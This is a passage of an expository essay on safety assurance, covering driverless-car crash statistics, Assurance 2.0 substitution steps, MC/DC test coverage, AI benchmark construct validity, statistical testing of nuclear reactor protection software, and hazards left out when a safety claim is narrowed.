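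Philip Koopman, a longtime automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against W. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a lower average does not make a vehicle acceptably safe if it moves risk onto particular people, such as pedestrians. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and the driverless cars that replace them injure 20 in cars and 40 on foot. Total injuries have fallen by 40%, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to ride in a driverless car, are now twice as likely to be hurt. Koopman also objects to excusing dangerous driving because of a good record elsewhere, which would not excuse a human driver who ran a red light and hit somebody.

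Waymo's reply, in effect, is to break the average down. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted for publication, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than its human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. If risk had moved from passengers to people outside the car, at least one of these groups should show a worse result than the benchmark, and none does. A more general reply is that nearly every road safety measure shifts some risk, and a city that refused any change that made one person worse off would have to forgo measures that save many lives.

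I find the first reply convincing for the groups that Waymo counted. It does not defend W, though, because the same average could have come from a fleet that was worse for pedestrians, so someone had to check the groups separately. This check gets harder as the groups get smaller. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A typical driver would have had about 1.2, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had none about 30% of the time. The reductions in airbag crashes and in injuries of any kind were statistically significant there, but these are mostly milder crashes. For wheelchair users in one city, or children on one school route, there may not be enough crashes of any kind to compare.

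Crash counts can also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo knew of no injuries, so these incidents did not affect its crash statistics, even though they put children getting on or off a bus at risk. A criterion about traffic rules can catch such violations. Waymo also puts its system through a safety review in addition to analysing crash data, and the comparison with human drivers was never meant to be the whole safety case.

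A better argument would therefore replace S with several claims: a lower total rate, no increase for any group that the data can distinguish, a cap on the risk to any one person like HSE's, and compliance with the rules that protect people whom the statistical claims cannot protect. It should also specify which driver and which roads the comparison uses. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they provide little evidence about motorways. The average human driver is also a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in the British Act, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

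### When a precise claim changes the subject

Koopman's objection is a case of an older problem in philosophy. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication" and gave four criteria for a good replacement. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. Temperature, for instance, replaced "warm". It is exact, appears in many laws of physics, and agrees with "warm" often enough for most purposes.

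As a replacement for "unreasonable risk", the rate of serious crashes per million miles does well on three of the criteria. It is exact and simple, and it is fruitful because engineers can use it to compare cities, software versions and companies. It may fall short on similarity, because two fleets with the same rate may differ in who gets hurt and why.

Carnap allowed a precise concept to differ considerably from the everyday one it replaces. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday word "fish" with a narrower concept that excludes whales, which he considered an improvement because it supports more general statements. But if a safety engineer narrows a concept in the same way, the new concept may leave out a way that people could get hurt. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but that it made no sense to ask whether it was true. A concretion step has to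 meet a stricter standard because its side-claim must be true. The author may narrow the concept, but must show that whatever it leaves out cannot make the broad claim false.

P. F. Strawson objected to the whole procedure in a 1963 essay on Carnap's philosophy. He argued that an exact scientific concept does not help someone who is puzzled by an everyday one, just as a physiology textbook does not help someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool.

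Both have a point about safety. Nobody can regulate a fleet of taxis using only the phrase "unreasonable risk". But an average over 271 million miles may not answer parents who ask whether the cars are safe near a school. To test whether the precise claim answers the original question, the author can describe a case in which that claim and the side-claim are both true, then ask the people who raised the question whether they would still call the system unsafe. If they understand the case and still would, the author has answered a different question.

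## How does a substitution step link a precise claim to what was measured?

Suppose the depot agrees that its vehicles are safe enough if they injure people less than once per million kilometres. The manufacturer cannot measure that rate before delivery. Its engineers can measure braking distances, count how many people a camera detects on a test track, and check code against requirements, but none of these results is an injury rate. Substitution steps connect these results to the claim about the injury rate, and a safety case usually needs several such steps between the precise claim near the top and the evidence at the bottom.

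In Bloomfield and Rushby's general form, property A of model P justifies property B of model Q. A "model" here is any description of the system from some point of view, such as a list of requirements, the source code or a simulation. Every model leaves things out, often for good reason. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that help people see what matters. But a claim can hold for one model and fail for another. For example, a vehicle may always stop within four metres in a simulation that treats the depot as flat, but overshoot on the ramp by the loading bay. As in a concretion step, the subclaim and the side-claim together must imply the claim above, so here the side-claim must account for the ramp.

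### The same property in a different model

In many substitution steps, the property stays the same and only the model changes. For example, software engineers often write requirements at two levels. A high-level requirement might be that a vehicle starts to brake within 0.3 seconds of a person stepping into its path. The low-level requirements might be that the camera software reports the person within 0.2 seconds and that the brake controller acts within 0.1 seconds of receiving the report. The property at both levels is correctness, and the engineers want to conclude that if the software is correct by the low-level requirements, it is also correct by the high-level one.

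They can argue for this informally by tracing, which means linking each high-level requirement to the low-level ones that are supposed to achieve it. Tracing exposes requirements that nobody has implemented, but it is less good at exposing low-level requirements that together fail to achieve the high-level one. If the report takes 0.05 seconds to travel from the camera to the brakes, the vehicle brakes too late even though every link is in place. A mathematical proof that the two models correspond would expose the problem, because nobody could complete it without an assumption about the delay. Bloomfield warns that people would still need to know whether the models apply to the real system and how far to trust the tools behind the proof.

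A large substitution step can be harder to justify than several small ones. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for both high-level and low-level requirements at its three most demanding levels, A to C. For the less critical Level D, it calls for only the high-level ones, so the argument must go directly from those to the code. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the side-claims for that step to be hard to justify. Each added step is another place where the argument can go wrong, but two independent steps that each deserve 99% confidence together deserve about 98%, which is more than a single large step that deserves 90%.

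### What the evidence is and what it means

In other substitution steps, the model stays the same and the property changes. These steps typically come just above the evidence, where Assurance 2.0 calls for two claims. The measured claim describes the evidence, for example "the software passed 5,000 tests without a failure". The useful claim is what that evidence means for the system, for example "the software is reliable enough for the depot".

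Writing both claims down makes it easier to notice when they don't match. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a story from the Second World War, in which the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. An obvious measured claim is that the fuselage suffers more damage than the engines, and an obvious useful claim is that armour on the fuselage would save more planes.

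But the measured claim is wrong, because all the holes were in planes that had survived. The counts show that a plane can survive more damage to its fuselage than to its engines. Read that way, they support putting the armour on the engines, and the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where the holes were missing. His conclusion also needs the side-claim that enemy fire hit the engines about as often per square foot as the fuselage. If gunners had rarely hit the engines, that would explain the low count.

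### What a theory has to show

When a substitution step changes the property, the author usually needs a theory, which is a separate, reviewed account of why a method of design, test or analysis supports a certain claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise software.

Suppose the vehicle's software applies the brakes if there is a person ahead and the vehicle is moving, or if somebody has pressed the emergency button. The whole rule is a "decision", and its three parts are "conditions". Full MC/DC coverage requires tests that make every decision come out both ways, give every condition both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough for this rule, although there are eight possible combinations:

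| Person ahead | Vehicle moving | Button pressed | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether a person is ahead, the first and third only in movement, and the last two only in the button. Comparing the tests in each pair therefore shows that the condition that differs matters.

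The measured claim is that tests written from the requirements achieved full MC/DC coverage. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code, meaning code that could never run. The core of the theory linking them is that a tool records which code ran during the tests, and code that ran is reachable. The theory can also support a claim that the software has no unintended functions. If engineers write tests only from the requirements, code that serves no requirement will probably not run, and it will show up as a gap in the coverage.

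According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the theory must explain how to do the testing and measure the coverage, why this is useful, what can go wrong, and which claims the results can support. Full coverage can support the claim that there is no unreachable code, but not the claim that there are no dangerous faults. If nobody thought about people standing behind a reversing vehicle, the requirements and the code will both omit them, and the tests can still reach full coverage. A calculation can also run correctly in every test and fail at a speed that nobody tried.

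The step also needs side-claims about how the manufacturer applied the theory:

- The engineers wrote the tests from the requirements, and did not add tests merely to make leftover code run.
- The coverage tool works, and the engineers used it on the version that the depot will receive.
- The compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the machine, added nothing that the tests missed.
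- The theory suits this kind of software.

The last side-claim would probably fail for the part of the vehicle that recognises people. A neural network's code consists mostly of additions and multiplications, with few decisions, so a handful of photographs may be enough to run nearly all of it. We would then learn almost nothing from full coverage about how often the network misses a person.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep theories outside the main argument because arguments are already large, and the people who assemble one cannot be experts in everything it relies on. Specialists can review a theory once, and many safety cases can then cite it, though the people writing each case still have to show that the theory fits. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines, so that engineers can see why a method supports a claim as well as how to carry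 it out. However, an error in a popular theory would affect every case that cites it.

### When a standard stands in for a failure rate

An author can also support a claim about failure rates by showing that the developers followed a standard. In aviation, DO-178C and the regulations around it treat Level A as suitable where the probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁹, usually per hour of flight, and Level D as suitable where it must be at most 10⁻³. The substitution step links the measured claim that the software meets the objectives for its level to the useful claim that it fails no more often than the corresponding number.

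DO-178C has 71 objectives, including full MC/DC coverage for Level A. The objectives cover things such as requirements, reviews and tests, but none measures a failure rate. The standard states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it.

Engineers cannot get the missing number from testing, because a billion hours is about 115,000 years. They also cannot get it directly from confidence in the development process. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the aviation rules seem to presume that faulty software will fail. On that assumption, engineers would need to be certain to within one in a billion that the software has no critical fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

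They explain differently why the practice works, starting from the rule behind the number, that nobody should expect a catastrophe in the life of an aircraft type. Software with no critical fault never fails critically, so if following the standard justifies 90% confidence that the software has no such fault, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail critically, however many flights it makes. For the other 10%, regulators can rely on experience from test flights and then from a small fleet that grows gradually.

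Aviation also has protections that have little to do with the software standard. Aircraft control systems are heavily redundant and repeat their calculations many times a second, so they often correct a small error almost immediately. Investigators examine incidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after problems with its batteries. If the depot's manufacturer advertised "Level A software", the depot would get the software without these protections, so it would have little reason to believe in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

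The inference also assumes that companies and regulators take the process seriously. Design faults caused the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, but Bloomfield and Rushby say the crashes do not refute the inference, because Boeing followed neither the spirit nor the letter of the safety requirements and the FAA's oversight was weak. They may well be right about Boeing, but if people explained every crash this way, no crash could count against the standard. The side-claim therefore needs its own evidence, from audits made before anything goes wrong.

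### Does the evidence separate the claim from its negation?

An assessor can judge a substitution by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, as with the test oracle earlier. If the software contained unreachable code, a report of full coverage would require a mistake somewhere, perhaps in the coverage tool. The report is therefore good evidence that the software has no unreachable code. It would be much weaker evidence for the claim that the software has no dangerous faults, because faulty software can reach full coverage almost as easily as sound software.

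The likelihood ratio is a simpler measure than Kemeny and Oppenheim's: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used its logarithm to weigh evidence when they were breaking codes in the Second World War. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that is positive for everyone who has a disease and for 10% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is

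P(positive | disease) / P(positive | no disease) = 1.0 / 0.1 = 10

A ratio of one would mean that the result did not help separate the sick from the healthy. Assessors who find such probabilities hard to estimate can use words instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "certain" stands for 1.0 and "surprised" for 0.1. If an assessor would be certain to see the evidence if the claim were true, and surprised to see it if the claim were false, the ratio is also 10.

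A high ratio doesn't make the claim probable. If 1% of people have the disease, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. An assessor therefore needs to ask both how strongly the evidence favours the claim and how plausible the claim was beforehand.

The same reasoning helps in choosing what evidence to collect next. Software that has passed a thousand tests would probably pass a hundred more of the same kind, even if it had a fault. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, may be a better use of the money because it could find faults that those tests would miss.

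### AI benchmarks and the missing theory

Developers of AI models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The measured claim might be that a model answered 92% of a benchmark's questions correctly, while the useful claim might be that it reasons well or is not biased. Often nobody has written down a theory that connects the two claims.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from the social sciences, where people have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed things such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a framework with four levels, and illustrate it with the problem of measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups:

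1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The researchers choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the practical means of counting, such as human annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up the results.
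4. The measurements are the counts for a particular set of outputs.

Moving from the first level to the second is much like concretion, and people who know nothing about software can take part. Someone with a disability might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a problem with the definition. An auditor might find that a bug drops one of the patterns from the total, which is a problem with the instrument and needs a different repair.

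Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often appear to jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Similarly, a claim about a model's "mathematical reasoning" could refer to "problem-solving abilities", the subject of the MATH benchmark, or to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, the subject of FrontierMath.

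In social science, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them coded.

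Bean and colleagues also show how a useful claim can go beyond what a benchmark tests. Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's high score on it would not show that the model can handle large numbers, which is difficult for language models.

Evaluators can use benchmark scores to check construct validity. Convergent validity means that if two benchmarks measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that a model with an above-average score on MATH should also be above average on FrontierMath if both measure mathematical skill. Discriminant validity requires scores to agree less closely when the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things.

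Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouping the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then checked whether the remaining 48 ranked the models similarly.

Two safety benchmarks for the same concept, whether bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often had a correlation close to zero or even negative. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but those for reasoning agreed with those for knowledge about as well as with one another. Sharing a scoring format (such as multiple choice, or answers graded by another AI model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, when a statistical model included both.

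Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). If a capable but biased model can score almost as well as a capable, unbiased one, the likelihood ratio of a high score is close to one, and the score is weak evidence that a capable model is unbiased.

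The correlations may be weak because bias has several parts that vary independently, rather than because the benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not go together. If so, a safety claim should name the kind of bias measured. Some benchmarks did pass the check. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed far better with other benchmarks of the same kind than with any group of capability benchmarks.

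*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, the nomological network. This is an explicit theory of how different abilities relate to one another, which researchers can test against benchmark scores without first settling whether a model "really" reasons. A safety case could cite such a theory in a substitution step, but it would also need evidence that the scores predict what happens in use. For a claim about bias in hiring, for example, the evidence would have to show that models with better scores treat otherwise identical job applications more equally.

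## What can be checked once the claim is precise? A worked example

For reactor protection systems, engineers have a theory that links test results to failures in use. Such a system monitors conditions in a reactor, such as temperature and pressure, and shuts it down when they leave the safe range. Each event that requires a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, is called a demand. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), the safety assessment of a British nuclear plant must include a figure for the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Engineers can estimate the software's share of that figure by testing the software with simulated demands.

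Suppose the safety case for an imaginary plant begins with the claim "The reactor protection system is adequately safe". The table shows four steps that narrow this claim, laid out like the steps for the depot's vehicles.

| What becomes precise | The claim after the step | The side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The risk that the system fails to shut the reactor down on demand is acceptable. | Nothing else that the system does could make it unsafe. |
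| Events | That risk is acceptable for the listed initiating events. | The list contains every event that requires a shutdown, apart from some that are too rare to matter. |
| Conditions | That risk is acceptable for those events, in plant configuration 7, for the next five years. | The plant will stay in configuration 7, and nobody will rely on the case after five years. |
| Threshold | In those conditions, the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. | Any pfd up to 10⁻⁴ is acceptable at this plant. |

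An operator might object to the side-claim about harm, because a system can also cause trouble by acting when nothing is wrong. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) describes tests at the energy company EDF that included checks for such unneeded actions.

The side-claim about the threshold depends on how often demands occur and on what else could stop the reactor. If the listed events happen twice a year in total, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ means an average of one failed shutdown in 5,000 years. That may be acceptable if a second, independent system can also shut the reactor down, but not if a failed shutdown would lead straight to a major release of radiation. The Sizewell B power station in England has two such systems. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that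 the target was 10⁻³ for the primary system, which relies on software, and 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired secondary one. The imaginary plant's software target is therefore ten times as strict as Sizewell B's.

### How many tests does the claim need?

If a system has a pfd of q, it handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − q, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence in the limit, engineers need so many demands that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of handling them all:

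(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 29,956

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n rises to 46,050. The same formula gives the number of tests for less demanding limits:

| Limit on the pfd | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Engineers have run tests on this scale for the two easier limits. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version of the primary system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, the level that ONR recommends. The EDF tests that Walker describes showed a pfd better than 10⁻² "with high confidence". They cost about £50,000 to £70,000, and took three to six months to specify and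 about six more to run and analyse.

The imaginary plant needs far more. If each simulated demand took an hour, one test rig would need more than five years to run all 46,050, which is longer than the claim lasts. One way round this is to run many tests at once on simulated hardware. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* credits the university's own research with making this possible. The safety case would then need another substitution step, from simulated to real hardware.

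### What 95% confidence does and does not mean

The 95% is a statistical confidence level, so a system that exceeds the limit would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system is within the limit, given that it passed, can be very different from 95%.

Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 protection systems, of which 100 never fail and 900 have a pfd just above the limit of 10⁻⁴. The 100 sound systems pass all 29,956 tests, but so do about 45 of the others, so only 69% of the systems that pass are within the limit. If 900 had been sound and 100 just above the limit, the figure would be over 99%.

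As with the medical test, the answer depends on what was likely beforehand, and British regulation reflects this. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that ONR wants both evidence of "production excellence", which includes meeting the relevant standards, and independent checks such as statistical testing. A common position of nuclear regulators, which ONR publishes, also treats it as widely accepted that testing the finished code is not enough to assess software.

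### From a test report to a pfd

Bloomfield and Rushby introduce Assurance 2.0 with a similar nuclear example that uses symbols instead of numbers. They begin with a test report that directly supports the claim that the pfd is *x*, with a certain confidence. They then separate the measured claim, that the system passed N tests, from the useful claim about the pfd, and link the two with a substitution step.

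Comparing how likely the measured claim is to hold for good and bad systems then reveals a flaw. A system that fails one demand in ten would also pass 30,000 tests if it were given about 33,300. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore change the measured claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

The words "and no other failures" matter because a manufacturer can repeat a test series. A system just above the limit has about a 5% chance of completing 29,956 demands without a failure, so in 14 attempts it will probably succeed at least once. In nuclear practice, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers who see a failure correct the software and restart the test series. That is reasonable if the correction works, but an assessor needs to see the earlier failures to judge whether it does.

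The substitution step needs several side-claims. Many of them come from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex on this kind of statistical argument is only advisory. For the imaginary plant, the side-claims are:

- The simulated demands have the same mix of events as the real ones will have.
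- The result of one test does not affect the result of another.
- The test oracle recognises every failure.
- The engineers carried out the test procedure correctly.
- The tested software is the version that the plant will run.
- The report includes every failure.
- The software and hardware together stay within the limit. Bishop and Povyakalo's method covers only software, so engineers have to estimate hardware failures separately. If hardware uses up half of the limit, the software needs twice as many tests.
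- The pfd stays the same for five years. The usual statistical model assumes this, as *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains, but sensors age and the mix of events can change.

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) applied statistical testing to a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Their automated platform fed in the signals for each test and checked for the shutdown signal. The oracle is relatively simple here, because every simulated event should make the system shut the reactor down.

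Independence is harder to be sure of. Engineers can reset the software to the same state before each test, but the results may still be linked, for instance if the tests are all unusually easy. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others, so 46,050 tests provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao point out that a system just above the limit would then pass them all with a probability of almost 99.99%.

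They also calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs of an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance of such a positive link between results. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look more like a fault in the testing than a sign of good software.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and the fall in confidence depends on what the assessor believes about the software. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple protection system has no faults never becomes less confident because of further failure-free tests. But the worry about faulty testing is sensible, and engineers can address part of it with little effort by planting a known fault in a copy of the software and checking whether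 the tests reveal it.

### How doubt accumulates

Each side-claim might be false, so confidence in the broad claim at the top will usually be lower than confidence in the pfd. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for calculating it. Suppose a claim C rests on a subclaim S and a side-claim W. The product rule is

P(C) = P(W) × P(S)

This is right if W and S are independent, or if the assessor judged each of them on the assumption that the rest of the case is true. The "sum of doubts" rule does not need either condition. C loses its support if W or S is false, and the probability that at least one of them is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. If doubt is one minus confidence, then

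doubt in C ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, after allowing for all the side-claims about testing, and 95% sure of each of the four side-claims in the first table. The product rule gives 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for the claim that the system is adequately safe. Adding the doubts instead gives 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which leaves 0.75. The remaining 23% or 25% is doubt about the argument, not the probability that the system is unsafe. For example, the plant might leave configuration 7 and the system might still work.

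Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the two results, but it could be higher if the doubts overlap. For example, if the same people listed the events and decided what counts as harm, one blind spot could make both side-claims false. Those two doubts would then lower confidence in the top claim less than two unrelated doubts would. If all five doubts overlapped completely, confidence in the top claim would still be 95%.

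The assessor can use the rules to decide where to spend money. With another 16,000 tests, the assessor might become 99% sure of the pfd instead of 95%, but the product rule would then give only 81% for the top claim. To reach 95% for the top claim, the assessor needs to be about 99% sure of each of the five claims. Some of the money for tests might therefore be better spent on checking the list of events.

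In a large safety case, the calculated confidence can become very low. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a tree in which every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim. With four such levels and 99% confidence in each item at the bottom, the product rule gives about 7% confidence in the top claim. They regard such figures as too pessimistic for judging whether a case is sound, and recommend them mainly for comparing the weak and strong parts of an argument.

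### When every test passes and the system is still too dangerous

According to a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reliability of software depends on how people use it. For example, a protection system may have to respond to both a loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube, and it will receive different temperature, pressure and water-level readings in each case.

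Suppose ruptured tubes cause 1% of the real demands at the imaginary plant, but the engineers never simulated one. The system fails on one ruptured tube in ten, and on one in 10,000 of all other demands. Its true pfd is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the limit, though the system passed every test. Even if it never failed on any other demand, its pfd would be ten times the limit. The engineers could run another million tests of the same kind without learning anything about ruptured tubes.

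The error in the argument depends on whether the list of initiating events includes ruptured tubes. If it does, the claim about the pfd is false, and so is the side-claim that the tests had the right mix of events. If it doesn't, the claim about the pfd may be true, because it covers only listed events, but the side-claim that the list is complete is false. An assessor who looks only at the tests and the pfd will miss that error.

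The fault would have been easy to find if anyone had thought of it. A system that fails on one ruptured tube in ten would get through 30 simulated ruptures without a failure only about 4% of the time.

Engineers can also get the mix wrong when they have tested every kind of event. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests, which support a pfd of about 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. The engineers expect one kind of event to cause 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six of those tests. If it causes 10.2% of demands, the tests support a pfd of only about 0.04, which is 40 times worse. With 300 extra tests of that kind, the figure would be about 0.002. With 300 extra tests of each of the five kinds, the tests would still support the original 10⁻³ even if the share of any kind were ten percentage points higher than expected.

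### What an assessor can now do

An assessor can name observations that would refute the claim. If software fails on a sequence of inputs, it will fail again whenever it receives the same sequence in the same state. The clearest refutation would therefore be a listed event that causes one in every 1,000 demands and on which the system always fails, because the pfd would then be at least ten times the limit.

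A single failure during the tests would remove the support they were meant to give, but the claim may still be true. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times better than the claim requires, would fail at least once in 46,050 tests about 37% of the time. Eleven failures would be strong evidence that the claim is false, because a system within the limit would have eleven or more less than 1% of the time.

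The assessor can also match the amount of evidence to the risk. If a second shutdown system makes a pfd of 10⁻³ acceptable, the engineers need 4,603 failure-free tests for 99% confidence instead of 46,050. Good evidence about the design may reduce the number of tests needed. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that the software was faulty and relied on extensive testing. If an assessor is instead 90% sure that the system has no critical fault, and tests show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands if it had one, the overall chance of failure on a random demand is at most 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴. This differs from the original claim because it leaves up to a 10% chance that the plant has a faulty system, whose pfd could be ten times the limit.

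At two demands a year, the system will face only ten in its first five years of service. A failure on any of them would be strong evidence against the claim, because a system within the limit has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing during that time. Ten successes would be very little evidence for the claim, because a system 100 times worse than the limit would also handle all ten about 90% of the time.

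Monitoring the side-claims is therefore more useful. The operator can compare the real mix of events with the mix in the tests, and recalculate the pfd if they differ. A failure at another plant might also reveal an event missing from the list, even if that plant uses different software. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) uses two databases of incidents and failures at American nuclear plants to study how digital systems fail, including failures that affect several components at once because of a shared cause.

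Finally, the assessor can say when the claim expires. It expires five years from now, or sooner if the plant leaves configuration 7. If someone changes the software, the tests stop being direct evidence. ONR's assessment guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) refers to licence conditions on periodic review, modification and testing. *Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain* (Bloomfield, 2024) recommends setting an "assurance horizon" for new technologies, beyond which the assurance no longer holds, and asks whether people can detect when they have passed it. At the imaginary plant, they can do so by checking the date, the software version and the configuration.

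Five years without a failure would not be enough to renew the claim, because ten successful demands add almost no evidence to that from 46,050 tests. The engineers would have to check again that the list of events is complete, that the tests still match the demands on the system, and that the hardware has not deteriorated. If they had installed new software, they would also need either a new series of tests or a convincing argument that the changes cannot affect a shutdown.

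## How do hazards disappear when a claim is narrowed?

If the engineers in the reactor example leave ruptured tubes off their list of events, the protection system can meet its limit for every listed event and still be too dangerous. Ruptured tubes are then an omitted hazard, a source of harm that the broad claim covers but the narrowed claim does not.

A hazard has dropped out of the argument if the precise claim and the side-claim can both be true while the broad claim is false. In that case, the argument is missing a condition needed to establish the broad claim.

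Suppose C is "The depot's vehicles are acceptably safe", and the manufacturer supports it with S, "A new model T vehicle travelling at 20 km/h on dry tarmac stops within four metres in at least 999 of every 1,000 emergency stops". The side-claim W is that the vehicles never go faster than 20 km/h. Every condition in this table could fail while S and W stayed true:

| Where the omission lies | A condition that the argument leaves out |
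|---|---|
| System boundary | The trailer stays attached to the vehicle. |
| Environment | The vehicle does not drive on ice. |
| Property | The vehicle does not swerve into someone beside it. |
| Kind of harm | The battery does not catch fire. |
| Human response | Cyclists behind the vehicle notice that it is stopping, and brake. |
| Time | The brakes still work as well after two years. |

M is all the missing conditions together. Some hazards fit more than one row of the table. For example, brakes that wear out early because of road salt involve both time and the environment. The table is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for classifying them.

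Doubt about a missing condition M limits confidence in C, however good the evidence for S. If C is false whenever M is false, then P(C) ≤ P(M). For example, if worn brakes would make the vehicles unacceptable, an assessor who is 80% sure that the brakes will last can be at most 80% sure that the vehicles are acceptably safe.

A general side-claim, such as "Nothing else could make the vehicles unsafe", would repair the logic. But a reviewer who has never thought about trailers is unlikely to think of them when reading it.

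### Correct proofs and servers that crash

Formally verified software is useful for studying omitted hazards because its developers have to write down the precise claim, as a specification of what the program should do. A computer then checks a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three programs with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that exchange messages and have to keep their data consistent.

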